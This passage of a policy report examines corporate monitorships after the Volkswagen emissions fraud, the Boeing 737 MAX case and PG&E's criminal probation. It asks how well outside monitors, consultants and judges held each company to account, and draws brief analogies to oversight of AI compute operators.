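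The original trick does not work in road tests, because there is no published pattern of speeds to recognize and the driver has to steer. The decree also required testing at a range of temperatures and air pressures, including some that the official test did not cover. Selecting cars at random made it harder for Volkswagen to prepare a special car for testing.

But the independent testing had to cover only six cars over three model years, although Volkswagen had put illegal software into more than half a million. Unless the EPA chose otherwise, the six came from the groups with the highest expected sales, so Volkswagen could predict which models the testing firm would test. Volkswagen also hired the firm, although the EPA had to approve the testing plan, which disclosed any earlier financial ties between Volkswagen and the firm.

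High emissions in a road test would not by themselves have shown that a car failed to qualify for certification, because American law had no standard for using such tests that way, as both sides acknowledged in the decree. The EPA could have treated high emissions as a reason to investigate, as regulators had after the West Virginia study. Publishing the results added some protection, since other engineers could examine the data. EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* lists Volkswagen's road-test reports for 2017 and 2018.

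As auditor, Thompson had to verify that Volkswagen had met its duties under the decree, including the road tests. The decree also required a yearly outside audit of the company's environmental management system, another check on procedures. Automotive World reports that the inspection company Bureau Veritas carried it out. Dozens of people reviewed how Volkswagen made decisions, while the decree guaranteed only two independent car tests a year. That balance looks wrong for a company whose offense was cheating on a test. A compute operator could cheat in a similar way by running only permitted work during a scheduled inspection, so the number and unpredictability of direct checks would matter there too.

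### The dispute over withheld documents

Thompson publicly criticized Volkswagen during his first year. In April 2018 he said it had failed to hold senior managers accountable and was slow to make a "true cultural change", according to Gardner Business Media's *Compliance Monitor Chides VW Secretiveness in Diesel Scandal*. In June he said it needed to become more open to new ideas and bad news. An American grand jury had indicted Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, in May, and German prosecutors had Rupert Stadler, the head of Audi, arrested a month later, although Volkswagen had long blamed the fraud on lower-ranking executives. Both men denied wrongdoing.

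Volkswagen withheld some information from Thompson, citing privacy rights and attorney-client privilege. In his first audit report, published on August 27, 2018, Thompson wrote that he disagreed with some of the privilege claims, according to Reuters' *U.S. monitor seeks more transparency from VW over emissions* (2018). Volkswagen promised to provide information more readily and to discuss the issue with him more often. Thompson's report also counted 176 "corrective actions" for Volkswagen in 2017 and another 240 in 2018, but gave no details, so readers could not tell how serious the problems were.

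Both settlements allowed Volkswagen to withhold material that might be privileged, or that it reasonably believed it could not lawfully hand over. It then had to work with Thompson toward a solution that satisfied him. Under the plea agreement, if they failed to agree, he could require Volkswagen to notify prosecutors in writing and explain its legal grounds. The prosecutors could then decide whether to ask for the material themselves. Thompson could complain to the Justice Department, but he could not force Volkswagen to disclose the material.

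Foreign privacy law further complicated the monitor's position. The plea agreement required him to respect data protection and labor laws, and it made Volkswagen responsible for advising him on local law. The company therefore helped define the limits of its own inspection. A monitor in that position needs independent advice on foreign law.

The consent decree was less clear. Its opening pages state that the laws of other countries "shall not affect" Volkswagen's obligations. But the clause on the auditor's access let the company withhold material if disclosure would conflict with "applicable law", and did not specify whether that included German law. Lawyers drafting a similar order for a company with foreign offices or data centers could avoid this argument by naming the laws that justify withholding material and setting a deadline for a judge to resolve any conflict.

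### The extension and the last audit

By November 2018, almost halfway through the three years, Thompson's team had reviewed thousands of pages and spoken with hundreds of employees, Shalal reported for Reuters. The team was only then about to start testing whether the new procedures worked. Thompson said both sides still had "a lot of work to do" before he could certify the program.

Thompson's second audit report came out on September 4, 2019. The following month Volkswagen obtained another 90 days, which moved the end of the monitorship to September 2020. The plea agreement allowed prosecutors to impose an extension of up to a year if the company failed to meet its obligations, but Volkswagen had asked for this one itself, as Reuters' *VW gets more time from US, auditor to comply with diesel settlement* (2019) reports. Volkswagen said it had more than 100 processes to evaluate and wanted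 time to fix any that fell short before Thompson decided on certification. The extension suggests that certification was more than a formality, though it also shows that the testing came late.

The third and final audit report followed in June 2020. Volkswagen announced that the report found no new violations and concluded that the company had met its obligations under the decrees. The word "new" implies that the earlier reports had recorded some violations, but Volkswagen did not describe them in its summary.

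### What Thompson certified

Thompson certified the compliance program in September 2020. The standard in the plea agreement was whether the program was "reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations" of anti-fraud and environmental laws. A program can meet that standard and still miss a violation. Volkswagen's own *Holistic integrity and compliance management system* goes further, describing a program that "will prevent, detect and punish" such violations.

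The certificate is good evidence that Volkswagen had built a substantial program and was using it. An outsider with a large staff had spent three years examining it, and had shown in 2018 that he was willing to criticize the company publicly. Volkswagen said it had adopted nearly 300 new or revised internal rules. Some of the changes could also affect decisions about engine software. Under the decree, for example, the people running certification tests no longer belonged to the department whose cars they were testing.

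Thompson said that success would take "continued vigilance", and he did not certify that every car was clean or that no employee would cheat again. Some parts of the group had not yet begun to introduce Volkswagen's new integrity and compliance system when the monitorship ended. Volkswagen planned to introduce it at about 850 companies by 2025, and 639 had begun to do so by the end of 2020.

Engineers already knew in 2006 that the software was improper, and some objected, but their supervisors overruled them, so a lack of rules was probably not the main problem. A new code of conduct helps only if engineers can take their objections above their supervisors. The whistleblower system and Thompson's view of the senior managers are therefore especially important, but the public cannot read his confidential reports on them.

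### Volkswagen since 2020

After Thompson left, Volkswagen still had a second outside auditor, whose term was due to run until August 2022. The company had accepted this auditor in September 2019 in a settlement with the EPA, to avoid exclusion from American government contracts. The appointment was a further consequence of the diesel fraud and is not evidence of new misconduct.

A U.S. Senate report later cited Volkswagen, BMW and Jaguar Land Rover for potential forced labor violations over parts in cars they sold in the United States, according to Compliance Week's *All Volkswagen articles*. Thompson had certified a program to prevent fraud and environmental violations, so the allegation is weak evidence about whether his work on emissions succeeded.

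A new emissions fraud might also take years to surface. Volkswagen began selling cars with the original cheating software in the 2009 model year, and the West Virginia study did not expose the excess emissions until 2014. A few years without a new discovery after the certification would therefore be weak evidence that the cheating had stopped. The decree required road tests only through the 2019 model year, which left regulators' ordinary checks and outside researchers to catch any later cheating.

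## Boeing: from no monitor to a consultant the company chooses

Boeing, like Volkswagen, deceived a regulator about a product it went on selling. Prosecutors did not ask for a monitor in 2021, called one essential in 2024, and in 2025 accepted a consultant Boeing would choose. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas who handled the case, thought the consultant was far too weak a safeguard but had to allow the deal.

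### The crashes and the 2021 agreement

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes had a software system, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had widened the range of conditions in which MCAS could act, and two of its technical pilots hid this from the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training pilots need. Airlines could therefore move pilots to the new plane without extra simulator time, which saved Boeing an estimated $243.6 million. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

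In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing reported to prosecutors on its own compliance program and had no monitor. Prosecutors thought a monitor was unnecessary because the misconduct was not widespread, senior managers had not facilitated it, and Boeing had already begun to improve its controls.

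The families learned of the deal too late to influence it. The Department had told their representative in February 2020 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and O'Connor later found that the Department had violated the families' legal right to be consulted. The families asked O'Connor to appoint a monitor himself. At a hearing in January 2023, the Department and Boeing assured him that the Department's supervision was enough, according to a brief by lawyers for some of the families (Cassell, Burns, Nicholson and colleagues, *Objection and Memorandum of Recognized Crime Victims' Representatives*, 2025). O'Connor concluded that he had no power to rewrite the agreement.

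### The door plug and the breach

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Boeing had no record of the removal. Later that month, the FAA said it would not approve any increase in 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, which reproduces Boeing's warnings to investors.

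Prosecutors had six months after the agreement's term ended to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises, and on May 14, 2024 they declared a breach. They accepted that Boeing had addressed the original fraud by setting rules for how its staff communicated with regulators and training them to follow those rules, but said it had not extended its anti-fraud program to its factories. Before Boeing delivers a 737 MAX to an American customer, an employee certifies to the FAA that the plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. That employee relies on the factory's records, so a missing or false entry can lead the employee to make a false statement to the FAA.

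The prosecutors paid particular attention to work done out of order. When workers miss a step or do it badly, someone has to fix it later and may have to remove parts already installed. Between 2021 and 2023, several of Boeing's own risk assessments identified a risk that this could lead to the delivery of an unsafe plane. Prosecutors concluded that senior executives still gave priority to moving planes through the factory. Boeing's compliance staff took no part in the assessments, so they never examined whether out-of-order work could lead to false records.

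Boeing did not concede the breach. It later let prosecutors attach the findings to a new agreement as the prosecutors' own views, and said it would contest them if the case went to trial. A monitor would not necessarily have caught the problem, since one who looked only at Boeing's dealings with the FAA might also have missed what was happening in the factories. But an outsider who could read the risk assessments and interview their authors would have had a better chance than prosecutors reading Boeing's reports.

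### The plea deal that O'Connor rejected

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the 2021 charge, serve three years' probation and hire a monitor. The Justice Department would select six candidates, Boeing could strike one, and the Department would choose from the rest. The monitor would report to the Department. Boeing would violate its probation if it failed to hire the monitor, but Judge O'Connor could not require Boeing to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a condition of probation. The Department argued that it had long experience with monitors and that this arrangement would spare the court's probation office the work.

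O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, 2024. His reasoning in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024) mostly concerned a clause that required the Department to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". The Department told him that it would choose on merit and that "diversity" covered things like professional background, but it also referred him to a 2021 executive order that defined diversity to include race. O'Connor found these explanations contradictory and concluded that the clause required the Department to consider race. He also worried that Boeing, which had set racial targets for its workforce, would use its one strike in a discriminatory way.

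O'Connor's other reason, which took about a page, was that the plea deal gave the court no role in choosing the monitor or in dealing with a company that ignored the monitor's advice. He thought the court needed that role because the Department had supervised Boeing for three years, and if Boeing had really breached the agreement, that supervision had failed. In ABC News's *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*, Todd Haugh, a business law expert at Indiana University, called the court's lack of a role a legitimate ground for rejecting a plea, but he could not recall any earlier corporate plea that had failed over diversity policy. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn't Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024) reports that law professors also said O'Connor had gone further than he needed to.

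A year later O'Connor recalled that he had rejected the plea partly because Boeing had "veto power" over the choice of monitor. That overstates Boeing's influence, since the company could strike only one of six candidates. The more serious weakness was that Boeing could have declined even a strong monitor's recommendations without risking a probation violation.

O'Connor could reject the plea deal but could not change its terms. The Department had told him in 2024 that it would go to trial if he rejected the deal, and he set a trial for June 2025. By then the Department was under a new administration and had reached another agreement with Boeing.

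### The agreement of May 2025

The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on May 29, required Boeing to pay a further penalty of $243.6 million. Together with the 2021 penalty, this came to $487.2 million, which the Department considered the legal maximum. Boeing also put $444.5 million into a fund for the families, about $1.3 million for each person who died, and its directors had to offer to meet the families. In return, the Department promised to ask O'Connor to dismiss the charge. It also promised not to prosecute Boeing further even if he refused, as long as Boeing kept to the agreement.

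Boeing must spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Spending since July 24, 2024, the date of the failed plea deal, counts toward the total, so Boeing could include ten months of spending from before it signed. Cassell and colleagues objected that nobody had disclosed what Boeing used to spend on these programs. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell how much of the $455 million is additional spending.

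The two-year agreement replaced the monitor with an "independent compliance consultant". Boeing proposes one person, whom prosecutors have 30 days to approve or reject. They may consider only whether the candidate has the right experience and has signed statements that they have no "ongoing" personal, professional or financial interest in Boeing and will not work for the company for two years afterwards. A former adviser to Boeing could therefore qualify as soon as their work for the company ended, which the Criminal Division's rules for monitors would not allow.

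The consultant helps Boeing assess its anti-fraud program, watches the company test it, and recommends improvements. The agreement calls for at least two reviews. Before each one, Boeing and the consultant send prosecutors a joint plan that sets out who will do what. The consultant's first report is due within a year of being hired, and another is due 30 days before the agreement ends. Boeing, the consultant and prosecutors meet at least every three months. Boeing may reject a recommendation but must tell prosecutors why. The reports are confidential.

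Some of the consultant's duties are as strong as a monitor's. A consultant who believes that someone at Boeing has committed a crime must tell prosecutors immediately and may tell Boeing only as the consultant and prosecutors think appropriate. The consultant should also report suspicions about senior managers or obstruction of justice directly to prosecutors. If Boeing withholds information without good reason, the consultant must report that too, and Boeing must not retaliate.

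The consultant may not review the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, which the agreement leaves to the FAA. For example, the consultant can check whether Boeing has a system for catching false factory records, but not whether a repair was sound. This limit was not entirely new, because the failed plea deal had also protected the FAA's authority.

Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer, not the consultant, certify the program at the end. At Volkswagen, Thompson certified it. The Boeing executives could face charges for a knowingly false statement, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. Still, prosecutors will decide whether Boeing has done enough based on reports from a consultant it chose and a certificate its own executives signed.

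The agreement does not name the consultant, and neither does the Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, last updated in July 2026. As Boeing told investors, the agreement's two-year term runs from the day the company hires the consultant, so it cannot expire before the end of May 2027 unless the Department ends it early. Prosecutors can extend the agreement by up to a year if Boeing does not meet its terms.

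### The Department's reasons

The Department argued that a trial could leave everyone worse off. In 2022 a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, the Boeing technical pilot whom prosecutors accused of deceiving the FAA. Boeing would also dispute the breach finding that allowed prosecutors to revive the charge. The Department did not think it had enough evidence to charge Boeing with an offense that made it responsible for the deaths.

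Even a conviction might not have brought the families any more money. Financial experts had spent more than 3,000 hours estimating the families' losses, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Boeing could have disputed the figure for each of the 346 victims at sentencing, and the law allows a judge to refuse restitution when the calculation becomes too burdensome. The agreement guaranteed the families money on top of the billions of dollars they had already received from civil settlements and the 2021 fund.

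Prosecutors said they had dropped the monitor because Boeing had improved. Boeing had given the FAA a plan for fixing its factories at the end of May 2024, so when the plea deal was outlined about a month later, it was too soon to judge whether the plan would work. In the following year prosecutors talked to the people at Boeing and the FAA responsible for the plan, and decided that Boeing no longer needed a monitor. The FAA had also promised to continue its closer oversight.

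Not all of the families wanted a trial. Relatives of 29 victims formally opposed the dismissal. A lawyer for 66 other families told the court that they did not oppose it, although some wanted a larger share of the money. One parent with children aged six and ten wrote that each notice about the case brought the grief back, and asked for the case to end soon.

### The objections

Cassell and colleagues answered that the Department had little to fear from a trial, because Boeing had already signed a confession. They also thought the maximum fine was far too low, because the Department had based it on what Boeing saved on training. They calculated that counting Boeing's wider gains would have allowed a fine of up to $5.2 billion, and that counting the losses Boeing caused would have allowed up to $22.3 billion.

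The families' strongest argument was against dropping the monitor. In 2024 the Department had called one "an essential mechanism for preventing future wrongdoing", even though Boeing had already submitted the factory plan that prosecutors later cited as a reason to do without one. The families' lawyers also doubted that the FAA could take the monitor's place, because it had been close to Boeing before the crashes. In April 2025 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had told a Senate committee that he personally had no problem with a monitor. The lawyers argued that Boeing had no reason to object to one if it meant to reform.

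The Department had good reason to secure the compensation, and it was reasonable to want a year's evidence before relying on the factory plan. But the risk of losing at trial explains only why it settled, not why it did so without a monitor. A non-prosecution agreement can include one, and Boeing had accepted one ten months earlier. The case for going without a monitor therefore depends on how much Boeing had improved, and most of the evidence for that isn't public. The Department had also been confident in its own supervision in January 2023, sixteen months before it declared Boeing in breach.

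Prosecutors could accept weaker outside oversight at Boeing partly because the FAA already had inspectors in the factories and could limit production. AI compute operators have no comparable regulator, so weaker oversight would be much harder to justify for them.

### The dismissal and the appeal

Prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop a charge they have filed, and O'Connor gave it on November 6, 2025, after hearing from the families. In his dismissal order, he agreed with the objectors on the main facts and wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He pointed out that the Department had first trusted Boeing to reform itself, then insisted on a monitor when that failed, and now trusted Boeing to choose its own consultant. When he asked how a consultant would stop a culture of fraud, the Department replied that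 the consultant would work "next to Boeing" to make sure the company dealt with the FAA's concerns.

O'Connor also called the Department's fear of losing a trial "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission to every element of the crime. O'Connor thought Forkner's acquittal proved little about the company, because Forkner had defended himself as a scapegoat for Boeing's wider failures. Boeing had also agreed in 2021 that prosecutors alone would decide whether a breach had occurred.

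None of this allowed him to refuse the dismissal. Under Fifth Circuit precedent, a judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith, and can refuse a dismissal only if something other than the public interest clearly motivated them, such as a bribe or personal dislike of a victim. Nobody had shown such a motive. A plea is different because it asks the judge to impose a sentence, so O'Connor had been free in 2024 to reject one that he thought harmed the public interest. The Department and Boeing then switched to a non-prosecution agreement, which he could not reject on that ground and which provided weaker supervision than the plea would have.

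At a hearing on February 5, 2026, thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The court refused on March 31, holding that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement and left nothing to challenge. It also found that the Department had consulted the families adequately before signing the new agreement, and it rejected their argument that prosecutors had run out of time to bring the charge again if Boeing broke its promises.

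The families had also argued that the dismissal was against the public interest. The Fifth Circuit held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to consider that question, so it did not endorse the consultant or contradict O'Connor's criticism. On May 22 the court declined to rehear the case and issued an amended opinion, and the decision took effect on June 18. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that payments from the families' fund were about to begin at the start of September.

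### How the Department's policy on monitors changed

Boeing's three deals came under three administrations, and each fits the Department's policy on monitors at the time. In his 2008 memo, Morford told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's likely benefits against the cost and disruption to the business. In an October 2018 memo, Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, made the test stricter by telling prosecutors to seek a monitor only where they saw a clear need and a clear benefit relative to the cost, and probably not where a company already had an effective compliance program. That memo was still in force when prosecutors decided in January 2021 that Boeing did not need a monitor.

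Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, reversed this in October 2021. She withdrew any earlier guidance that treated monitors as exceptional or undesirable, and told prosecutors to require a monitor whenever they needed one to make sure a company kept its promises. The 2024 plea deal followed this approach.

The diversity clause first appeared in 2018, in a deferred prosecution agreement with another company, and the Department could not tell O'Connor what policy had prompted it. The Department did not add similar language to its manual for prosecutors until 2023. In their 2025 agreement, Boeing and the Department promised instead to consider only the consultant's qualifications and merits.

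Matthew Galeotti, then running the Criminal Division, issued new rules on May 12, 2025, seventeen days before Boeing signed. They tell prosecutors to consider four things:

- how likely the company is to commit another crime that seriously harms American interests
- whether a regulator or another government body already oversees it effectively
- how good its compliance program and culture are when it settles
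- whether it can test and update its controls by itself

The expected benefits of a monitor must also outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. When prosecutors do require a monitor, the cost should be proportionate to the seriousness of the offense and to the company's profits, size and current risks, so monitors now have capped hourly rates and approved budgets. The Department's explanation for dropping Boeing's monitor closely follows the questions about other regulators and the state of the compliance program.

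Galeotti's division also reviewed existing monitorships and ended some of them early, including two at the mining and trading company Glencore. A company that has really changed should not have to keep paying for a monitor. But if companies come to expect early release whenever policy changes, they have more reason to delay expensive reforms. Prosecutors can also end Boeing's agreement early if they decide that circumstances have made the reporting unnecessary.

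The Department's March 2026 exemption from monitors would not have covered Boeing, which had not reported itself. Prosecutors still apply Galeotti's test in Criminal Division cases outside that exemption.

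## Pacific Gas and Electric: a utility on criminal probation

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in Northern California, so no court could realistically shut it down. It was on probation for felonies from January 2017 to January 2022. A monitor oversaw it throughout, and for most of that time the judge intervened far more than O'Connor could at Boeing. During those years, PG&E's equipment started wildfires that killed more than 100 people.

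### The San Bruno explosion and the sentence

On September 9, 2010, a 30-inch PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, and burned for hours while employees tried to shut off the gas. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes (Dalton 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*). The company's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), fined it $1.6 billion.

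A federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies in August 2016. Five were violations of pipeline safety law between 2007 and 2010. PG&E had known that its records for larger pipelines were inaccurate or incomplete, and had not properly assessed pipes after their pressure rose too high. The sixth was obstructing the federal accident investigation. PG&E had given investigators a policy under which it did not treat many of its oldest urban pipelines as high-risk. It then tried to withdraw the document, claiming it was an unapproved draft, although it had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*.

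Judge Thelton Henderson sentenced PG&E to the maximum fine and the maximum term of probation in January 2017. The fine was $3 million, though prosecutors had originally sought $562 million, KQED reported. Henderson also ordered the company to spend up to $3 million on advertisements describing its crimes and to perform 10,000 hours of community service. Senior employees had to do 2,000 of those hours, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*.

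Prosecutors and PG&E jointly chose Mark Filip, a former deputy attorney general, as monitor. Henderson's January 2017 order gave him stronger backing than Thompson had under Volkswagen's plea agreement. If PG&E withheld a document as privileged, Filip could ask the judge to read it privately and decide whether the privilege applied. If PG&E rejected a recommendation, prosecutors would give a written opinion, and either side could then take the dispute to the judge. Filip also had to publish a final report.

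But his assignment was narrow. It covered gas pipelines and the company's ethics and compliance program, and the order did not mention power lines. It included 15 technical requirements, such as testing the strength of 500 miles of pipe within two years. He could not override the CPUC or make PG&E act against the commission's instructions.

### The wildfires and the judge's new conditions

In October 2017, nine months into probation, wildfires involving PG&E equipment killed 22 people in Northern California. In November 2018 a worn hook on a transmission tower failed and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 84 people. PG&E entered bankruptcy in 2019. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter (Los Angeles Times, *PG&E didn't prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says*, 2020).

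Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, extended the supervision to PG&E's electric network. From April 2019 PG&E had to obey every law on clearing trees near power lines and meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan. Filip's team had to make unannounced inspections. PG&E could not pay dividends until it complied with the tree-clearing laws, a sanction that hurt shareholders without cutting off anyone's power.

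Alsup kept adding conditions. Filip listed them in his final report, published with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021). In May 2019, Alsup ordered PG&E's directors and top executives to visit San Bruno and Paradise and meet victims. In 2020, he made the company hire about 30 of its own inspectors to check the contractors doing its tree work. That year he also required it to record the age of critical parts on its transmission towers.

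Filip began inspecting tree work in May 2019 and reported to Alsup in July. His team had found more than 400 cases in which contractors failed to remove or trim hazardous trees, including three involving trees that touched power lines or were within a foot of them, according to the Associated Press (2019). More than half of the stretches of line he checked did not meet PG&E's own standard for the work. KQED reported that one contractor had falsely claimed to have dealt with a dangerous tree. Alsup ordered PG&E to respond, and the company said it was sending a second set of inspectors over the same lines.

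The work improved that autumn and then slipped. In 2020 Filip wrote that PG&E was missing nearly five problem trees per mile, up from about one in late 2019, NBC Bay Area reported. PG&E also did only 6.3% of its most thorough tree work in 2020 in the riskiest tenth of the areas it had ranked for fire danger. Its 2019 target was a number of miles, and miles without dangerous trees were the quickest to finish. In a later letter, Filip reported that 92% of the miles PG&E had counted toward that target by November had needed no trimming, according to Courthouse News.

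Alsup also pressed PG&E to switch off dangerous lines before windstorms. The company objected strongly, partly because customers depended on the power. He reluctantly decided not to order the shutoffs, but PG&E then adopted them on its own. He later wrote that in 2019, when PG&E used them most widely, none of its local distribution lines started a fire, despite severe winds. A high-voltage transmission line did start the Kincade Fire that year.

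Customers complained about the outages, and PG&E changed its rules to leave more lines on. In September 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Alsup blamed the looser rules. But the shutoffs also caused harm. Filip found that PG&E repeatedly failed to warn everyone affected, including some customers registered for medical reasons.

### Alsup's verdict

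Alsup published *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) on January 19, 2022, six days before probation ended. He counted at least 31 wildfires that PG&E had started while on probation. They burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures, and killed 113 people. He wrote that he had tried to rehabilitate the company and "must acknowledge failure". He added that PG&E had "gone on a crime spree" and remained "a continuing menace to California".

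KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* reports 111 deaths. Filip's list of wildfire victims has 113 names, but it includes two people who died in a 2015 fire, before probation began, which may explain the difference.

The 2021 Dixie Fire, the second largest in California's history, convinced Alsup that PG&E still prioritized keeping the power on over safety. At dawn on July 13, PG&E learned that two customers on a remote ten-mile line had lost power. A tree had fallen on the line and was slowly heating up against a live wire. The only other customer, a railroad, had backup batteries, so PG&E could have switched the line off without inconveniencing anyone. It left the power on until a worker reached the spot at 4:40 that afternoon, by which time the fire had started.

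### Why supervision fell short

Henderson had designed the supervision around the crime PG&E had already committed. For about two years, Filip examined gas pipelines while the greater danger was in the electric network. By the time he started inspecting trees, the 2017 fires and the Camp Fire had killed 106 people. A broader order might not have prevented those fires, but Filip could have looked for the problems before the Camp Fire.

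The maintenance backlog was also too large to clear in the time left. Alsup thought PG&E had been falling behind on tree clearance for decades and was still at least seven years from catching up. In mid-2021 the company had more than 500,000 unfinished repair orders on its electric equipment, and it estimated that completing them would cost over $3 billion. An inspection in August 2019, for example, found a rotten wooden crossarm on a pole. PG&E was supposed to repair it by February 2020 but never did, and in June 2021 the crossarm failed and started a small fire.

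Alsup blamed PG&E's reliance on contractors for much of the sloppy tree work. He thought the company used them to save on wages and to have someone to blame in court. PG&E said it could not find enough qualified tree inspectors, and he replied that it could hire and train its own. Turnover at the top made things worse, with five chief executives and at least 45 directors serving during the monitorship.

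Alsup had few penalties left to threaten PG&E with. Henderson had already imposed the largest fine the law allowed, and a company cannot go to prison. Taking much more money from a bankrupt utility could have left less for clearing trees or raised customers' bills. The dividend ban avoided some of this problem, but it did not make contractors more likely to notice dangerous trees.

PG&E also largely met the state's numerical targets for fire prevention while its equipment kept causing fires. It had planned to do its more thorough tree work on at least 2,450 miles of line a year, but the CPUC approved a target of 1,800 miles for 2020 and 2021. PG&E met its yearly goal for strengthening the network in 2019 and 2020 only by counting lines it rebuilt after fires. Alsup had made these targets conditions of probation, so PG&E could satisfy part of his order without doing the most useful work first.

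Probation ended on schedule despite its poor results, on a date PG&E had always known. Some victims asked Alsup to extend it, but the closest precedent seemed to forbid a term longer than five years. Alsup thought later law had weakened that precedent, but prosecutors did not ask for an extension and he would not order one on his own.

### What improved during probation

The monitor's original assignment, gas pipeline safety, went much better. Filip confirmed that PG&E had tested 540 miles of gas pipeline against the required 500 and upgraded 397 miles for internal inspection against the required 300. No gas pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. When dangerous pressure surges became more common in 2020, Filip alerted senior managers, who brought forward extra training, and there were fewer large surges in 2021.

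PG&E had started some of these reforms before Filip arrived, so he was not responsible for all of them. The company also had eleven years to fix its gas system, but only four years after the 2017 fires to fix its electric system. Filip thought the ethics program now met federal standards, although many long-serving employees still doubted that managers wanted to hear bad news.

Some of the electric work improved too. In 2021 PG&E did more than 80% of its thorough tree work in the riskiest tenth of its ranked areas. Of the trees Filip's team checked after that work, 99.5% met the standard. PG&E's lines run past so many trees that Filip estimated it had still missed about 60,000 across its high-risk areas. But when he inspected poles and other local equipment, he found that PG&E's inspectors had missed physical problems on 12% of the structures he sampled in 2019 and 27% in 2021.

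PG&E's own account, *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), emphasizes climate change. The share of its territory officially at high risk of fire rose from about 15% in 2012 to more than half. PG&E said it had spent about $12 billion on wildfire safety in five years and replaced its board and senior managers. One new director, Benjamin Wilson, had been deputy monitor at Volkswagen. Alsup accepted that drought and heat made the fires worse, but saw that as a reason to clear trees faster.

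In late July 2021, with the Dixie Fire still burning, PG&E adjusted equipment on many risky lines so that it would cut power faster when it detected a fault. The company reported about 80% fewer reportable fires on those lines than the average for the previous three years. Alsup wrote that the change would have prevented the Dixie Fire, and asked why PG&E had not made it earlier.

At a hearing, Alsup complained that five years of probation had gone "down the drain". The prosecutor, Noah Stern, disagreed and pointed to the gains in gas safety, and Alsup conceded that calling it a total waste was an overstatement, according to Courthouse News. Probation clearly failed to protect the public from wildfires while it lasted. But two of PG&E's most effective defenses, the planned shutoffs and the faster cutoffs, date from those years, and Alsup had urged the company to adopt the shutoffs.

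### California's six-step process

The CPUC had already prepared its own way of increasing the pressure. In May 2020, as a condition of letting PG&E leave bankruptcy, it adopted a process that gives outsiders more control if the company keeps failing. The CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out six steps:

1. PG&E submits a plan to correct the problem, and CPUC staff check its progress.
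2. The CPUC inspects more often and can audit safety spending, and PG&E's chief risk officer appears before it every quarter to report progress.
3. An independent monitor helps write the plan and must approve it.
4. PG&E hires a restructuring officer from an outside list, with an executive's powers to carry out the plan.
5. The CPUC asks a state court to appoint a receiver, who runs the company but cannot sell it.
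6. The CPUC reviews PG&E's operating license and can add conditions or revoke it.

PG&E normally moves through these steps in order, but a serious event can take it straight to a later one. Steps 4 and 5 are the most useful part of the design because they change who runs the company while the power stays on. A data center with many dependent customers might need something similar. Revoking the license is a much less believable threat, since someone would still have to run the network. Utility Dive reported that regulators said they hoped never to reach that step.

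So far the CPUC has used only the first step. It began an inquiry in November 2020, less than six weeks after Filip told Alsup that PG&E was not putting the riskiest lines first. It placed PG&E in Step 1 for that reason in April 2021 and released it in December 2022, after the company completed the required corrections. The CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* lists no later placement.

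The Dixie Fire raises doubts about how readily the CPUC would move PG&E to a later step. Step 2 can apply when an incident destroys at least 1,000 homes or commercial buildings and PG&E appears to have broken the rules or managed its network carelessly. The fire destroyed 1,329 structures, though some may not have been homes or commercial buildings. The CPUC considered such a move in August 2021 but never made it.

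### The safety monitor and results up to 2026

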